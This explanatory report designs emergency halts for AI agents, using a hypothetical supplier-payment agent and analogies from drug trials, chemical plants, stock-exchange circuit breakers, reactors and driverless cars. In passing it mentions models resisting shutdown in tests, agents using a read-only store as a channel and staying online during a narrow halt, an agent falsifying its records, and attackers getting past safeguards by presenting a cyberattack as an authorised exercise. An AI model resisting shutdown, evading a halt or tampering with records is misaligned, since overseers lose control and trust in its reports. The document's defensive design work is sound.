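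Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used solution in 1979. It uses the z-score, which is the difference between the two groups of patients divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. With a single look, the boundary is 1.96. With several evenly spaced looks, the boundary at look number *i* is *a / √i*, where *a* is a constant that keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. For five looks, *a* is 4.562. The table gives the boundaries, with the matching probabilities from a course exercise at the University of Athens.

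| Look | Share of the data collected | z-score needed to stop | Chance of a result this extreme at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 2.26% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 4.14% |

Early in a trial, only an overwhelming result justifies stopping. By the end, the boundary is close to what it would have been without any interim looks, so the method requires few extra patients. In one example from the University of Washington, a trial with four looks needs 168 patients in each group instead of 165. An alternative that uses the same boundary at every look needs 195.

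Stopping for harm may require a lower boundary than stopping for benefit, as a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s showed. Doctors were so sure that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would save lives that the investigators proposed to test only for benefit. The trial's board added a boundary for harm. By September 1988, 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or suffered cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. The harm boundary was not yet in force, but this result would have crossed it.

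The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and it decided to continue the trial whichever group it was. By April 1989, the count was 35 in one group and 13 in the other. The board then learned that the group with 35 was taking the drugs, and the result had crossed the boundary for harm. Members checked for mislabelled pills and errors in assigning patients, found neither, and stopped two of the three drugs. When the trial continued with the third, they accepted twice as high a risk of wrongly finding harm as of wrongly finding benefit.

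An AI company could copy much of this. An outside board could approve the payment agent's triggers, check its records for drift every few months, and publish its recommendations. The rules should be written down before the agent starts work. Drug regulators are moving in the same direction. Pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* describes an international draft that calls for decision rules fully specified in advance and a documented separation between the sponsor's team and the board.

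But a board that meets twice a year can't respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. The O'Brien-Fleming boundaries would also be a bad model for urgent halts, because they limit how often chance alone stops a trial but don't account for the harm done by waiting. Halting a runaway agent prevents the most harm in the first few minutes, so it would be a mistake to demand the strongest evidence then, as these boundaries do.

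### The alarms at La Porte

A good trigger is useless if nobody understands it. On 15 November 2014, a release of methyl mercaptan, a poisonous gas, killed four workers at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) shows that the alarms worked but the staff misread them.

Workers had spent days trying to clear a blocked pipe. Small leaks from this work set off 32 gas alarms in the 17 hours before the disaster. At 2:51 a.m., new alarms signalled high pressure. Staff blamed water collecting in a vent pipe, a familiar problem, and the shift supervisor and an operator went separately to drain it. But the vent pipe was full of liquid methyl mercaptan, which escaped into the building when someone opened the valves.

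Between 3:24 and 3:26, three gas detectors went off. The control room operator acknowledged the alarms but was concentrating on the pressure and later did not remember them. Control room staff took about 40 minutes from the start of the release to realize how serious it was. Meanwhile, colleagues ran in to help without breathing equipment because the building had no sirens or lights to warn them. Two of the four people who died had gone in to rescue others.

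The 32 earlier alarms had all signalled real gas leaks, but none had led to disaster, and staff had come to regard both the alarms and the smell as normal. Even someone reasoning from that record alone might have estimated a chance of about one in 33, or 3%, that the next alarm would be serious. That was ample reason to clear the building, because lives were at stake and the worst result of clearing it was an unnecessary evacuation. The plant's emergency manual required a plant-wide alarm whenever a detector signalled a leak.

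DuPont had also set its detectors to sound at 25 parts per million, although the legal ceiling for workers' exposure was 10. The CSB found that the plant's bonus scheme may have discouraged employees from reporting incidents and near misses, and a company needs those reports to set its limits properly.

The payment company could easily repeat these mistakes. If 100 of its monitor's 109 alarms are false, staff will soon expect the next one to be false. Each alarm should come with a written explanation of what it may mean and what to do first, and the person who interprets it should not be busy keeping payments moving. That person also needs a deputy on every shift. At La Porte, the shift supervisor was supposed to explain the chemical hazards to the emergency team, but he was among the dead, and his designated backups did not work nights or weekends.

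## Choosing how much to stop, and in what order

Once the evidence justifies a halt, someone has to decide how much to stop. Staff can act sooner if they have options short of a full shutdown. If a company can only leave its agent running or shut it down, staff will hesitate over every doubtful alarm, because a needless shutdown costs $50,000.

### Six graded measures

Graded measures are halts ordered from the narrowest and most easily reversed to the widest. The table lists six for the agent that pays suppliers. The costs are assumptions about what the company loses if it uses a measure when nothing is wrong.

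| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost if needless | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | One flagged batch of payments | Everything else | $500 | Release the batch, in minutes |
| Require approval | Payments that no person has approved | Reading invoices, matching them to orders, preparing payments | $1,500 a day | Drop the requirement, in minutes |
| Withdraw a tool or credential | All payments through one account | The agent's other tools, including any other way to pay | $20,000 | Issue and test a new credential, within an hour |
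| Pause one agent | All new work by that agent | Payments already ordered, and the company's other agents | $50,000 | Match the records to the bank's and restart, in hours |
| Pause all agents of a kind | The same agent at, say, four subsidiaries | Other kinds of agent | $200,000 | Do the same work four times, over a day or more |
| Withdraw the model | Every agent and user that relies on it | Programs that called the model, with orders it has already issued | Falls on all the provider's customers | Restore access, often in stages over days or weeks |

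Requiring approval takes less work than it sounds. The agent handles about 270 batches a day, and reviewing each for five minutes takes some 22 hours, or nearly three people's working day. Approval only works if the reviewers really check the batches, because reviewers who approve everything let the bad payments through and add a delay.

Narrow measures have to exist before anyone needs them. If the payment agent shares a password with the company's payroll program, withdrawing the password also stops wage payments. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when the US government's order covered only foreign nationals. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the two models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass the government had pointed to.

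### Where each halt takes effect

Each measure has to act somewhere. The six places that Perez identifies have different controllers, which limits what any one company can do.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | Other tools and routes the program may try |
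| The server where the program runs | Deployer or cloud company | Copies that start elsewhere |
| The servers where the model runs | Model provider | The program, which keeps running with requests under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, if the only control is over who may buy them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything outside the building; the logs may also suffer |

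The deployer can take the three narrowest measures at the tool interfaces without anyone's permission, and can usually pause its own agent by stopping the program. Only the provider can withdraw the model. Cutting off processors or power is a poor way to stop a single agent, because the same equipment normally serves many customers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Perez counts such a channel as another place to intervene, beyond those listed. Closing the agents' channel would have left each one running but made it harder for them to work together.

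Each of these places gives control over only the agent's next step, not over what it has already done. A settled payment is an entry in another bank's books, and reversing it requires someone else to act, such as the supplier issuing a refund. Inside the company, if the agent has overwritten a supplier's bank details, they also stay wrong after it stops, and the next person to pay that supplier by hand will send the money to the wrong account.

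### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

Some systems are more dangerous just after a sudden stop than while they are running. A refinery, for example, holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve without accounting for this can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore set the order of the shutdown in advance. Automatic valves and trained operators follow that order, with relief valves and physical containment as backups if a step fails.

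The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways to stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A category 1 stop suits a heavy spinning blade if its motor can brake it faster than friction would. A category 2 stop suits a robot arm that would drop its load without power.

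For the payment agent, a category 0 stop would mean shutting down its server in the middle of a batch. In a category 1 stop, the company would block new batches, let the agent record the payment it is making, and then shut it down. A category 2 stop would leave the agent idle with its passwords still valid.

Category 1 is the best default, because it takes a few seconds and saves hours of working out who got paid. But it relies on the agent to finish its work properly. If the agent may be falsifying records, or could do unacceptable harm in those few seconds, the company should use category 0 and sort out the payments afterwards. Category 2 is suitable only when nobody doubts the agent, for example while the bank is closed for maintenance.

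Regulators also use controlled stops. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect at once but let aircraft already in the air fly on to their "soonest planned landing".

A system can also be dangerous after it has stopped. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez notes that regulators responded by addressing what crews must do to secure a stopped train.

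### A safe state for the payment agent

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", but it does not define one. For the payment agent, a usable definition has five conditions:

- No new payment can leave by any route open to the agent.
- Staff know whether each payment already ordered is waiting, on hold at the bank or settled, and the company's records agree with the bank's.
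- Nothing will start later by itself, such as a payment run scheduled for midnight or an automatic retry.
- A complete copy of the logs exists where the agent cannot alter it.
- Somebody can pay urgent bills by hand.

The system can be in a safe state even if wrong payments have already settled, since no halt can undo them. Staff must still list those payments, ask for the money back and mark the invoices so that nobody pays them twice.

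If the bank delays each payment, some bad ones will still be on hold when the agent stops. Stopping the agent does not cancel these payments, so somebody has to cancel them before the bank releases them.

The steps should therefore come in this order:

1. Ask the bank to freeze all outgoing payments, including those on hold.
2. Withdraw the agent's payment credentials.
3. Copy the logs.
4. Let the program record the payment it is making, then stop it and cancel its scheduled tasks.
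5. Have the provider stop any requests from the agent that the model is still processing.
6. Compare the company's records with the bank's, cancel the bad payments and release the good ones.

The first two steps are urgent because they stop the loss from growing. Starting with the model would be a mistake because the program could keep making payments the model had already ordered. A company can avoid the third step by continuously sending the logs to a separate store. Perez similarly recommends keeping essential records beyond an agent's reach, because records an agent can change remain vulnerable even if someone later stops the agent.

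An agent that runs an essential service also needs a substitute. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down a country's desalination plants. Even after the agent was halted, the plants would need days to recover. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough, for example, to triage patients or authorise payments.

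### Testing whether a halt is proportionate

Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use a four-step test to judge whether a government has restricted a right too severely. The test works equally well for judging whether a halt is too severe. Suppose the payment agent receives an e-mail with new bank details for a supplier, accepts them without checking, and prepares a payment of $80,000 to the new account. A monitor flags the payment.

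A halt should serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, and should not be used to win an argument with the department that bought the agent.

**Would the measure help?** If the program already has the order to pay, stopping the model might do nothing, but holding the payment at the bank would help.

**Would a milder measure work as well?** Holding only the one payment is the mildest measure, but an agent that accepted one forged e-mail as real may have accepted others. Requiring approval for every payment to a recently changed account would guard against those too. Pausing the agent would protect the company no better against this fraud, so pausing fails this test.

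If five accounts have changed recently, a clerk can phone all five suppliers in an hour. That hour is worth spending to protect $80,000, even if the alarm has only an 8% chance of being real, because the expected loss is still $6,400.

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, and this search covers the second and third steps. The fourth step matters when even that measure costs too much. If the only way to prevent a $300 overpayment were to pause the agent at a cost of $50,000, the company should let the payment go through and ask for a refund.

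### Narrow halts need less evidence

Under the threshold formula, a halt that costs less is justified at a lower probability that the alarm is real. With a 15-minute check at $10,000 a minute, the threshold is 0.3% for holding one batch, about 1% for requiring approval, 12% for withdrawing the payment credential, and 25% for pausing the agent.

The company can require approval of every payment while staff check an alarm, instead of choosing between checking first and halting first. About 8% of its monitor's alarms are real, which is too few to justify pausing the agent at this rate of loss but more than enough to justify requiring approvals. With 100 false alarms a year, needless approvals cost $150,000, compared with $1.35 million for always checking first and $5 million for always pausing the agent. Even if the approvers let through a tenth of the bad payments, the total would be only about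 $285,000.

Wider halts do not always need more evidence. Pausing the agents at all four subsidiaries costs $200,000, but if the agents share the fault and each is losing $10,000 a minute, delay also costs four times as much, so the threshold stays at 25%. But the threshold applies to the chance that all four agents have the fault, so the company needs a reason to think they do, such as a software update that all four received that morning.

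The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every 737 MAX, all of which shared a design, before anyone had established the cause of two crashes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the order and, as Perez recounts, faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

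### When the fault is not where it seems

The 0.3% threshold assumes that holding one batch stops the whole loss. On an ordinary day, an average batch contains only about $7,300 of payments. If the fault affects other batches too, holding this one saves at most that amount, and the threshold rises to about 6%. The hold is still worthwhile at 8%, but most of the loss continues, and staff may relax because they think they have dealt with the problem.

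The same formula indicates when to use a wide halt at once. Let *p* again be the chance that the alarm is real, and let *q* be the chance that a real fault lies outside the part the company would stop with a narrow halt. The wide halt is worth its extra cost when *p × q* exceeds the threshold for the wide halt. (This ignores the $500 for the narrow one.)

At $10,000 a minute, the threshold for pausing the whole agent is 25%, so an ordinary alarm with *p* at 8% can never justify it. At $100,000 a minute, the threshold is about 3%, and for the same alarm the company should pause the agent if *q* is above 40%. Strong evidence can justify a pause even at $10,000 a minute. If the agent has edited its own payment records, *p* might be 90%, and a *q* of 28% is then enough. An agent that has falsified one record could easily have falsified others, so the company should pause it.

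Knight Capital's staff stopped too little in 2012. They tried to repair the servers when they could have disconnected the whole system without knowing which server was at fault. OpenAI's interruption of its tests in early July 2026 was also too narrow, because rebuilding one service did not keep the agents off the internet.

A company should start with a wide halt when it can't locate the fault, when the agent has found a way around a narrow halt, or when one more harmful act would be unacceptable. It can then restart the parts it has cleared. This works better if the wide halt is easy to reverse, which is another reason to practise reaching a safe state.

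### Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

Regulators of driverless and driver-assisted cars have used halts of very different widths.

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Tesla, December 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A car drove on with a pedestrian underneath | Weak safeguards against inattentive drivers | Cars repeatedly entered closed construction zones |
| What stopped | All driverless operation in California | No cars; an update restricted one feature | Driverless freeway driving in California |
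| What continued | Testing with a safety driver | More than 2 million cars | City service; freeway tests with a specialist aboard |
| How it ends | Cruise satisfies the regulator | The update stays | Waymo proves that its fixes work |

The Cruise case began in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. According to the suspension order from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023), the taxi braked hard and came to a complete stop. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Pulling over is often a sensible way for a car to reach a safe state after a collision, but this taxi should have stayed still. The DMV concluded that the second movement had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

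InsideEVs reports that before suspending Cruise's permits, the California DMV asked the company to halve its fleet after an incident involving a fire engine. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of accidents, but each remaining car is as dangerous as before. On 24 October the DMV suspended both driverless permits immediately. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set length and did not affect testing with a safety driver.

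A narrower halt would have been hard to design, since a pedestrian can end up under a car on almost any street. The DMV also doubted Cruise's evidence. It found that Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the car's first stop and had not mentioned the second movement. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reports that Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the full video. If the DMV was right, it had good reason to order a broad halt, because it could not rely on Cruise to tell it how far the fault extended.

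Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars without taking any off the road. Perez describes how the company sent them a software update to address problems with Autosteer, which steers while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The update added warnings for inattentive drivers and restricted the feature. This kind of halt causes little disruption and needs little evidence, but it protects people only if drivers heed the warnings. In April 2024, after further crashes, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had been enough. A wider halt would have disabled Autosteer until Tesla had shown that the new warnings worked, while still leaving every car on the road.

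California has since given the DMV more choice. Under the rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 28 April.

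The order of 11 November 2026 limits where Waymo's cars may drive by banning them from California freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Milder measures had already failed. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, updated its software and resumed in late July, and MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) notes that earlier DMV restrictions had also not prevented the new incidents.

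Stopping the city service too would have been much more disruptive, because it provides over half a million trips a week. Many of those passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do. If that is even roughly right, a full suspension could have injured more people than it protected.

Waymo went beyond the order and also paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. This makes sense if the cars there run similar software, because they would have the same fault.

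A Waymo car that misreads construction zones and police cars at 65 miles an hour on the freeway may also misread them at 25 on city streets. The lower speed makes a mistake less deadly, which may justify leaving the city service open. But if Waymo's cars start driving into closed city streets, the DMV should extend the halt to city streets without waiting for someone to be hurt.

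## Deciding which halts a machine may carry out alone

If a halt must take effect within seconds, a machine has to carry it out, because nobody can read an alert and decide that quickly. When minutes are available, a company can use either a machine or a person, and policymakers tend to prefer a person. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a "human in the loop", someone who reviews the system's output, as the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

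### Why people make poor emergency stops

Someone who watches a system that nearly always works has little to do, and their attention fades. If a clerk watched all 100,000 batches the payment agent handles in a year, a bad one would come up about once every five weeks. People also tend to trust a machine's output over their own doubts, which is called automation bias. And they lose skills they no longer use, so after a year of watching, the clerk may be worse at matching invoices to orders than on the first day.

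Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, review these failures and add a simpler one, which is that the person may be in the toilet at the crucial moment. They call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", a name taken from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, but it can just as easily combine the person's slowness with the machine's rigidity.

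Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasize that officials may use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green found that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors escape blame for the harm an algorithm causes. Green would require agencies to submit evidence that their form of oversight works for public review before they adopt an algorithm.

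Green's finding probably applies even more strongly to emergency halts, because a clerk who must stop a payment run within three minutes has no time to think, unlike an official reviewing a benefits claim. A company can check by planting fake invoices and counting how many the clerk stops.

People catch errors when they can review cases one at a time. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. The error rate was much lower when a person had reviewed the case, but still very high at 44%.

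Supervisors who can't control a system may still take the blame for it. In August 2017, ten sailors died when the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and two helmsmen missed a notice in tiny type showing which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such failures are often outside the person's control and warns lawmakers against "scapegoating".

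Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state what the person is there to do. Someone who corrects errors needs the power to change the result, and enough time and records to do it well. Someone who stops the system in an emergency mainly needs a working button and an assurance that they won't lose their job over a false stop. American railway rules also require designers of automatic train controls to give operators adequate warning before they have to act, which is rarely possible with a three-minute deadline.

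### What can go wrong with automatic halts

*The red flag for AI?* (Palmer, 2026) compares human review of every AI decision to a British law of 1865 that made a man with a red flag walk 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. Palmer would rely on testing, live monitoring and automatic circuit breakers, and keep human review for decisions that seriously affect an individual. The engineer Rahul Chandel goes further in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM), proposing to build compliance rules into the software.

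A reader's comment on Chandel's article objects that this transfers power from regulators to the people who design the system. Chandel replies, correctly, that people would still write the rules, but that doesn't answer the objection. Someone who sets a limit of $20,000 a minute is deciding thousands of future cases without seeing any of them, and may have left the company years before the limit blocks a legitimate payment run.

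Mistakes can also set off automatic halts. In 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved sharply within five minutes, and extended this to other listed shares a year later. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* notes that erroneous trades triggered some of these pauses. An attacker can also trigger a halt deliberately, for example by e-mailing an odd invoice after learning that such invoices freeze a company's payments.

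### How stock exchanges halt trading

American exchanges introduced automatic halts in 1988, after the crash of the previous October. The present version works like this:

1. Every second, a central data system compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its closing value the day before.
2. If the index is down 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, which halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes.
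3. If the fall reaches 13% after trading resumes, they halt for another 15 minutes.
4. At 20%, they close for the day.

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

Another mechanism, called limit up-limit down, covers single shares. It blocks trades priced outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5%, 10% or 20% either way, depending on the share's price. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because it blocks bad trades before they happen, a single typing error should no longer cause a pause.

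The whole market halted four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt | Deepest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms. It concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the exchanges were judging their own arrangement, and nobody knows how the market would have behaved without it. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, also found that the halts generally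 calmed trading, though Investment Executive reports that the study also found a wider gap between buyers' and sellers' prices afterwards.

People are slow to carry out a halt even in ideal conditions. Staff at the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index halted trading by hand. They were on an open conference call, expecting the announcement, and had nothing to decide, but they still took about a minute each time. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

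Small automatic halts can also add up to a large disruption. On the morning of 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening, and limit up-limit down paused trading 1,278 times. Exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts, according to an estimate reported in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Traders price such a fund by looking at the shares it holds. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, other safeguards had kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening. Without those prices, the funds plunged, which caused more pauses. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) says the exchanges made matters worse by responding inconsistently.

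The same could happen to the payment company. If an automatic halt stops the program that supplies purchase orders, the agent's invoices will no longer match any orders, and the agent's monitor may halt it too.

An approaching halt can speed up the fall that triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains this "magnet effect" with a model of investors who fear being stuck with shares they can't sell. As prices near the limit, those investors sell while they can, which makes prices fall faster, makes a halt more likely, and leads others to hurry to sell. In data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, the researchers found that volatility rose as the market neared a halt, and rose more steeply close to the limit.

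The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It notes that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 before turning back, and that after each of the four halts it fell past 7% but did not reach 13%. This evidence is weak because the theory is about how fast prices fall as they approach a limit, and on 16 March the halt came one second after the opening. Chen and colleagues had far more observations, although the index fell by 6% or more on only five days in their period.

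China's experience suggests that tight limits make the problem worse. China introduced a market-wide halt at 5% in January 2016 and abolished it after it took effect on two of its first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to its volatility. Chen, interviewed by Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, advises setting limits well outside normal fluctuations and looking for direct signs that the market has stopped working. For the payment agent, a run of payments with no matching order would be such a sign. A limit on volume would trip at busy quarter-ends. It would also give managers who know about it a reason to rush their invoices through first, which could trigger the halt.

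Limits also go out of date. The first American limits were set in points on the Dow Jones index, and in 1988 the lower one, 250 points, was a 12% fall. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. Two halts ended trading early on 27 October, and SEC staff concluded that the fall had not justified them. The payment company's limit of $20,000 a minute will likewise become too low as the company grows.

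### Reactors and chemical plants

Unlike exchanges, nuclear reactors don't restart automatically after a halt. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If temperature, pressure or another reading crosses a limit, the protection system cuts the current and the rods drop into the core within seconds, stopping the chain reaction. A power failure has the same effect. The core still gives off heat, so other equipment has to keep cooling it.

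Under American rules, a protective action must finish once it starts, and an operator must deliberately return the protection system to normal. A reading that falls back below the limit therefore can't interrupt the shutdown or restart the reactor.

Reactors also compare several sensors, and many designs trip when any two of four agree. Voting of this kind can reduce both missed stops and false stops. The payment agent's monitor catches 90% of bad batches and wrongly flags one good batch in a thousand. With three such monitors, and a halt whenever two agree, the company would catch

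*3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%*

of the bad batches. False alarms would fall from about 100 a year to one every three years or so. As with two monitors, the gain would be smaller if they tended to misread the same invoices.

Chemical plants keep the emergency stop separate from the controls that run the process. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, controller and valves, and is used only to bring the plant to a safe state. If the ordinary level gauge sticks and a tank starts to overfill, a separate sensor can still trigger the inlet to close. Engineers grade these systems by how often they fail when needed. Even the lowest grade requires a system to fail less than one time in ten, so the payment agent's single monitor, which misses exactly one in ten, would not meet it.

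A separate system still needs testing. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. The independent switch that should have shut off the flow failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Attackers can also compromise a separate system. In 2017, intruders planted malicious software in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the controllers shut the plant down.

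The program that halts the payment agent should run on a different server, use a different password, and read the bank's records instead of the agent's. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a halt must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

### When the machine and the operator disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were heading for a collision over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two workstations, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automatic collision avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

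Either source's instructions would probably have worked if both crews had followed them. The rules at the time did not make clear which source took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it, and bar controllers from interfering once a pilot reports an instruction from the system.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators overrode an automatic safety system that was working. Early on 28 March 1979, a fault cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from a reactor. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel made the valve seem closed, although it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but operators cut them back because a gauge seemed to show too much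 water, and the core partly melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But Crootof and colleagues caution against blaming the operators alone, since no instrument showed whether water still covered the core. The operators lacked the feedback that, as Manheim and Homewood point out, any kind of control requires. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later told operators to keep emergency cooling pumps running until specified readings showed that the core was safely cool.

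Both accidents support letting a machine act alone, but the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 are evidence against it. An automatic flight-control system with a design flaw contributed to both crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials did not explain it adequately.

Whoever designs a halt should therefore decide in advance whether the person or the machine prevails when they disagree, based on what each can see and what stopping would do. If a known safe state exists, either should be able to stop the system, and neither should be able to cancel the other's stop without meeting a condition set beforehand. The payment clerk could then freeze payments that the monitor classifies as normal, but could not release a batch that the monitor had held without, say, phoning the supplier. Two planes on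 a collision course have no safe state to fall back on, since they could still collide if both climb or both descend. In such cases, having a fixed order of priority matters more than which side comes first.

### Halts that begin with silence

A driver who collapses cannot press an emergency stop. Many trains therefore have a dead-man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver stops holding it down. But the weight of an unconscious driver's body can also hold it down. In January 2003, the driver of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the dead-man's pedal down. The train left the track at high speed, and seven people died. Other trains have devices that require the driver to respond at intervals, which an unconscious driver cannot do.

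A company can apply the idea to an agent's permissions. Suppose the payment agent's credential lasts for 15 minutes and a separate server renews it every five. If renewals stop, the agent can keep paying for at most 15 minutes, which limits further losses to $150,000 at $10,000 a minute. The credential has at least ten minutes left when a network failure begins, so a shorter failure does not cause it to expire. The limit also applies to any copy of the agent running elsewhere.

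If a server renews an agent's credential regardless of what the agent is doing, the credential's expiry is no safeguard. The server should renew it only if the monitor is working and has raised no alarm. Asking a person to click "renew" every five minutes would be no better than automatic renewal, because the person would soon click without thinking.

Permission can also be required for individual actions. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, proposes that a military AI system should pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. Low-stakes, reversible actions would need no approval. A mechanism outside the model would enforce this, because attackers can get around a model's own safeguards by misdescribing the task. In a large cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, they did so by presenting the work as an authorised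 defensive exercise. Aborting by default is a good rule for attacks, but not for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because doing nothing may cause the most deaths.

Some proposed AI chips would need regular renewal to keep running at full speed. In one version, each chip carries a digitally signed licence for a fixed amount of computing, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. This could halt a system whose location nobody knows, as long as it runs on such chips. Most chips already in use lack the feature, though. A lapsed licence would also stop a hospital's software along with a dangerous agent if both ran on the same chip. An attacker could steal the signing key to keep forbidden systems running, or block renewals to stop permitted ones. Long licences with early warnings would prevent many accidental stops, but would make the halt too slow for most emergencies.

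### A rule for AI systems

A reasonable rule is to automate halts that are narrow, brief and reversible, and to have a person decide whether to extend, widen or lift them. Lifting a halt needs a person because the halt can hide the fault that caused it. While payments are on hold, the monitor will detect no bad payments going out, whether or not the agent still has the fault.

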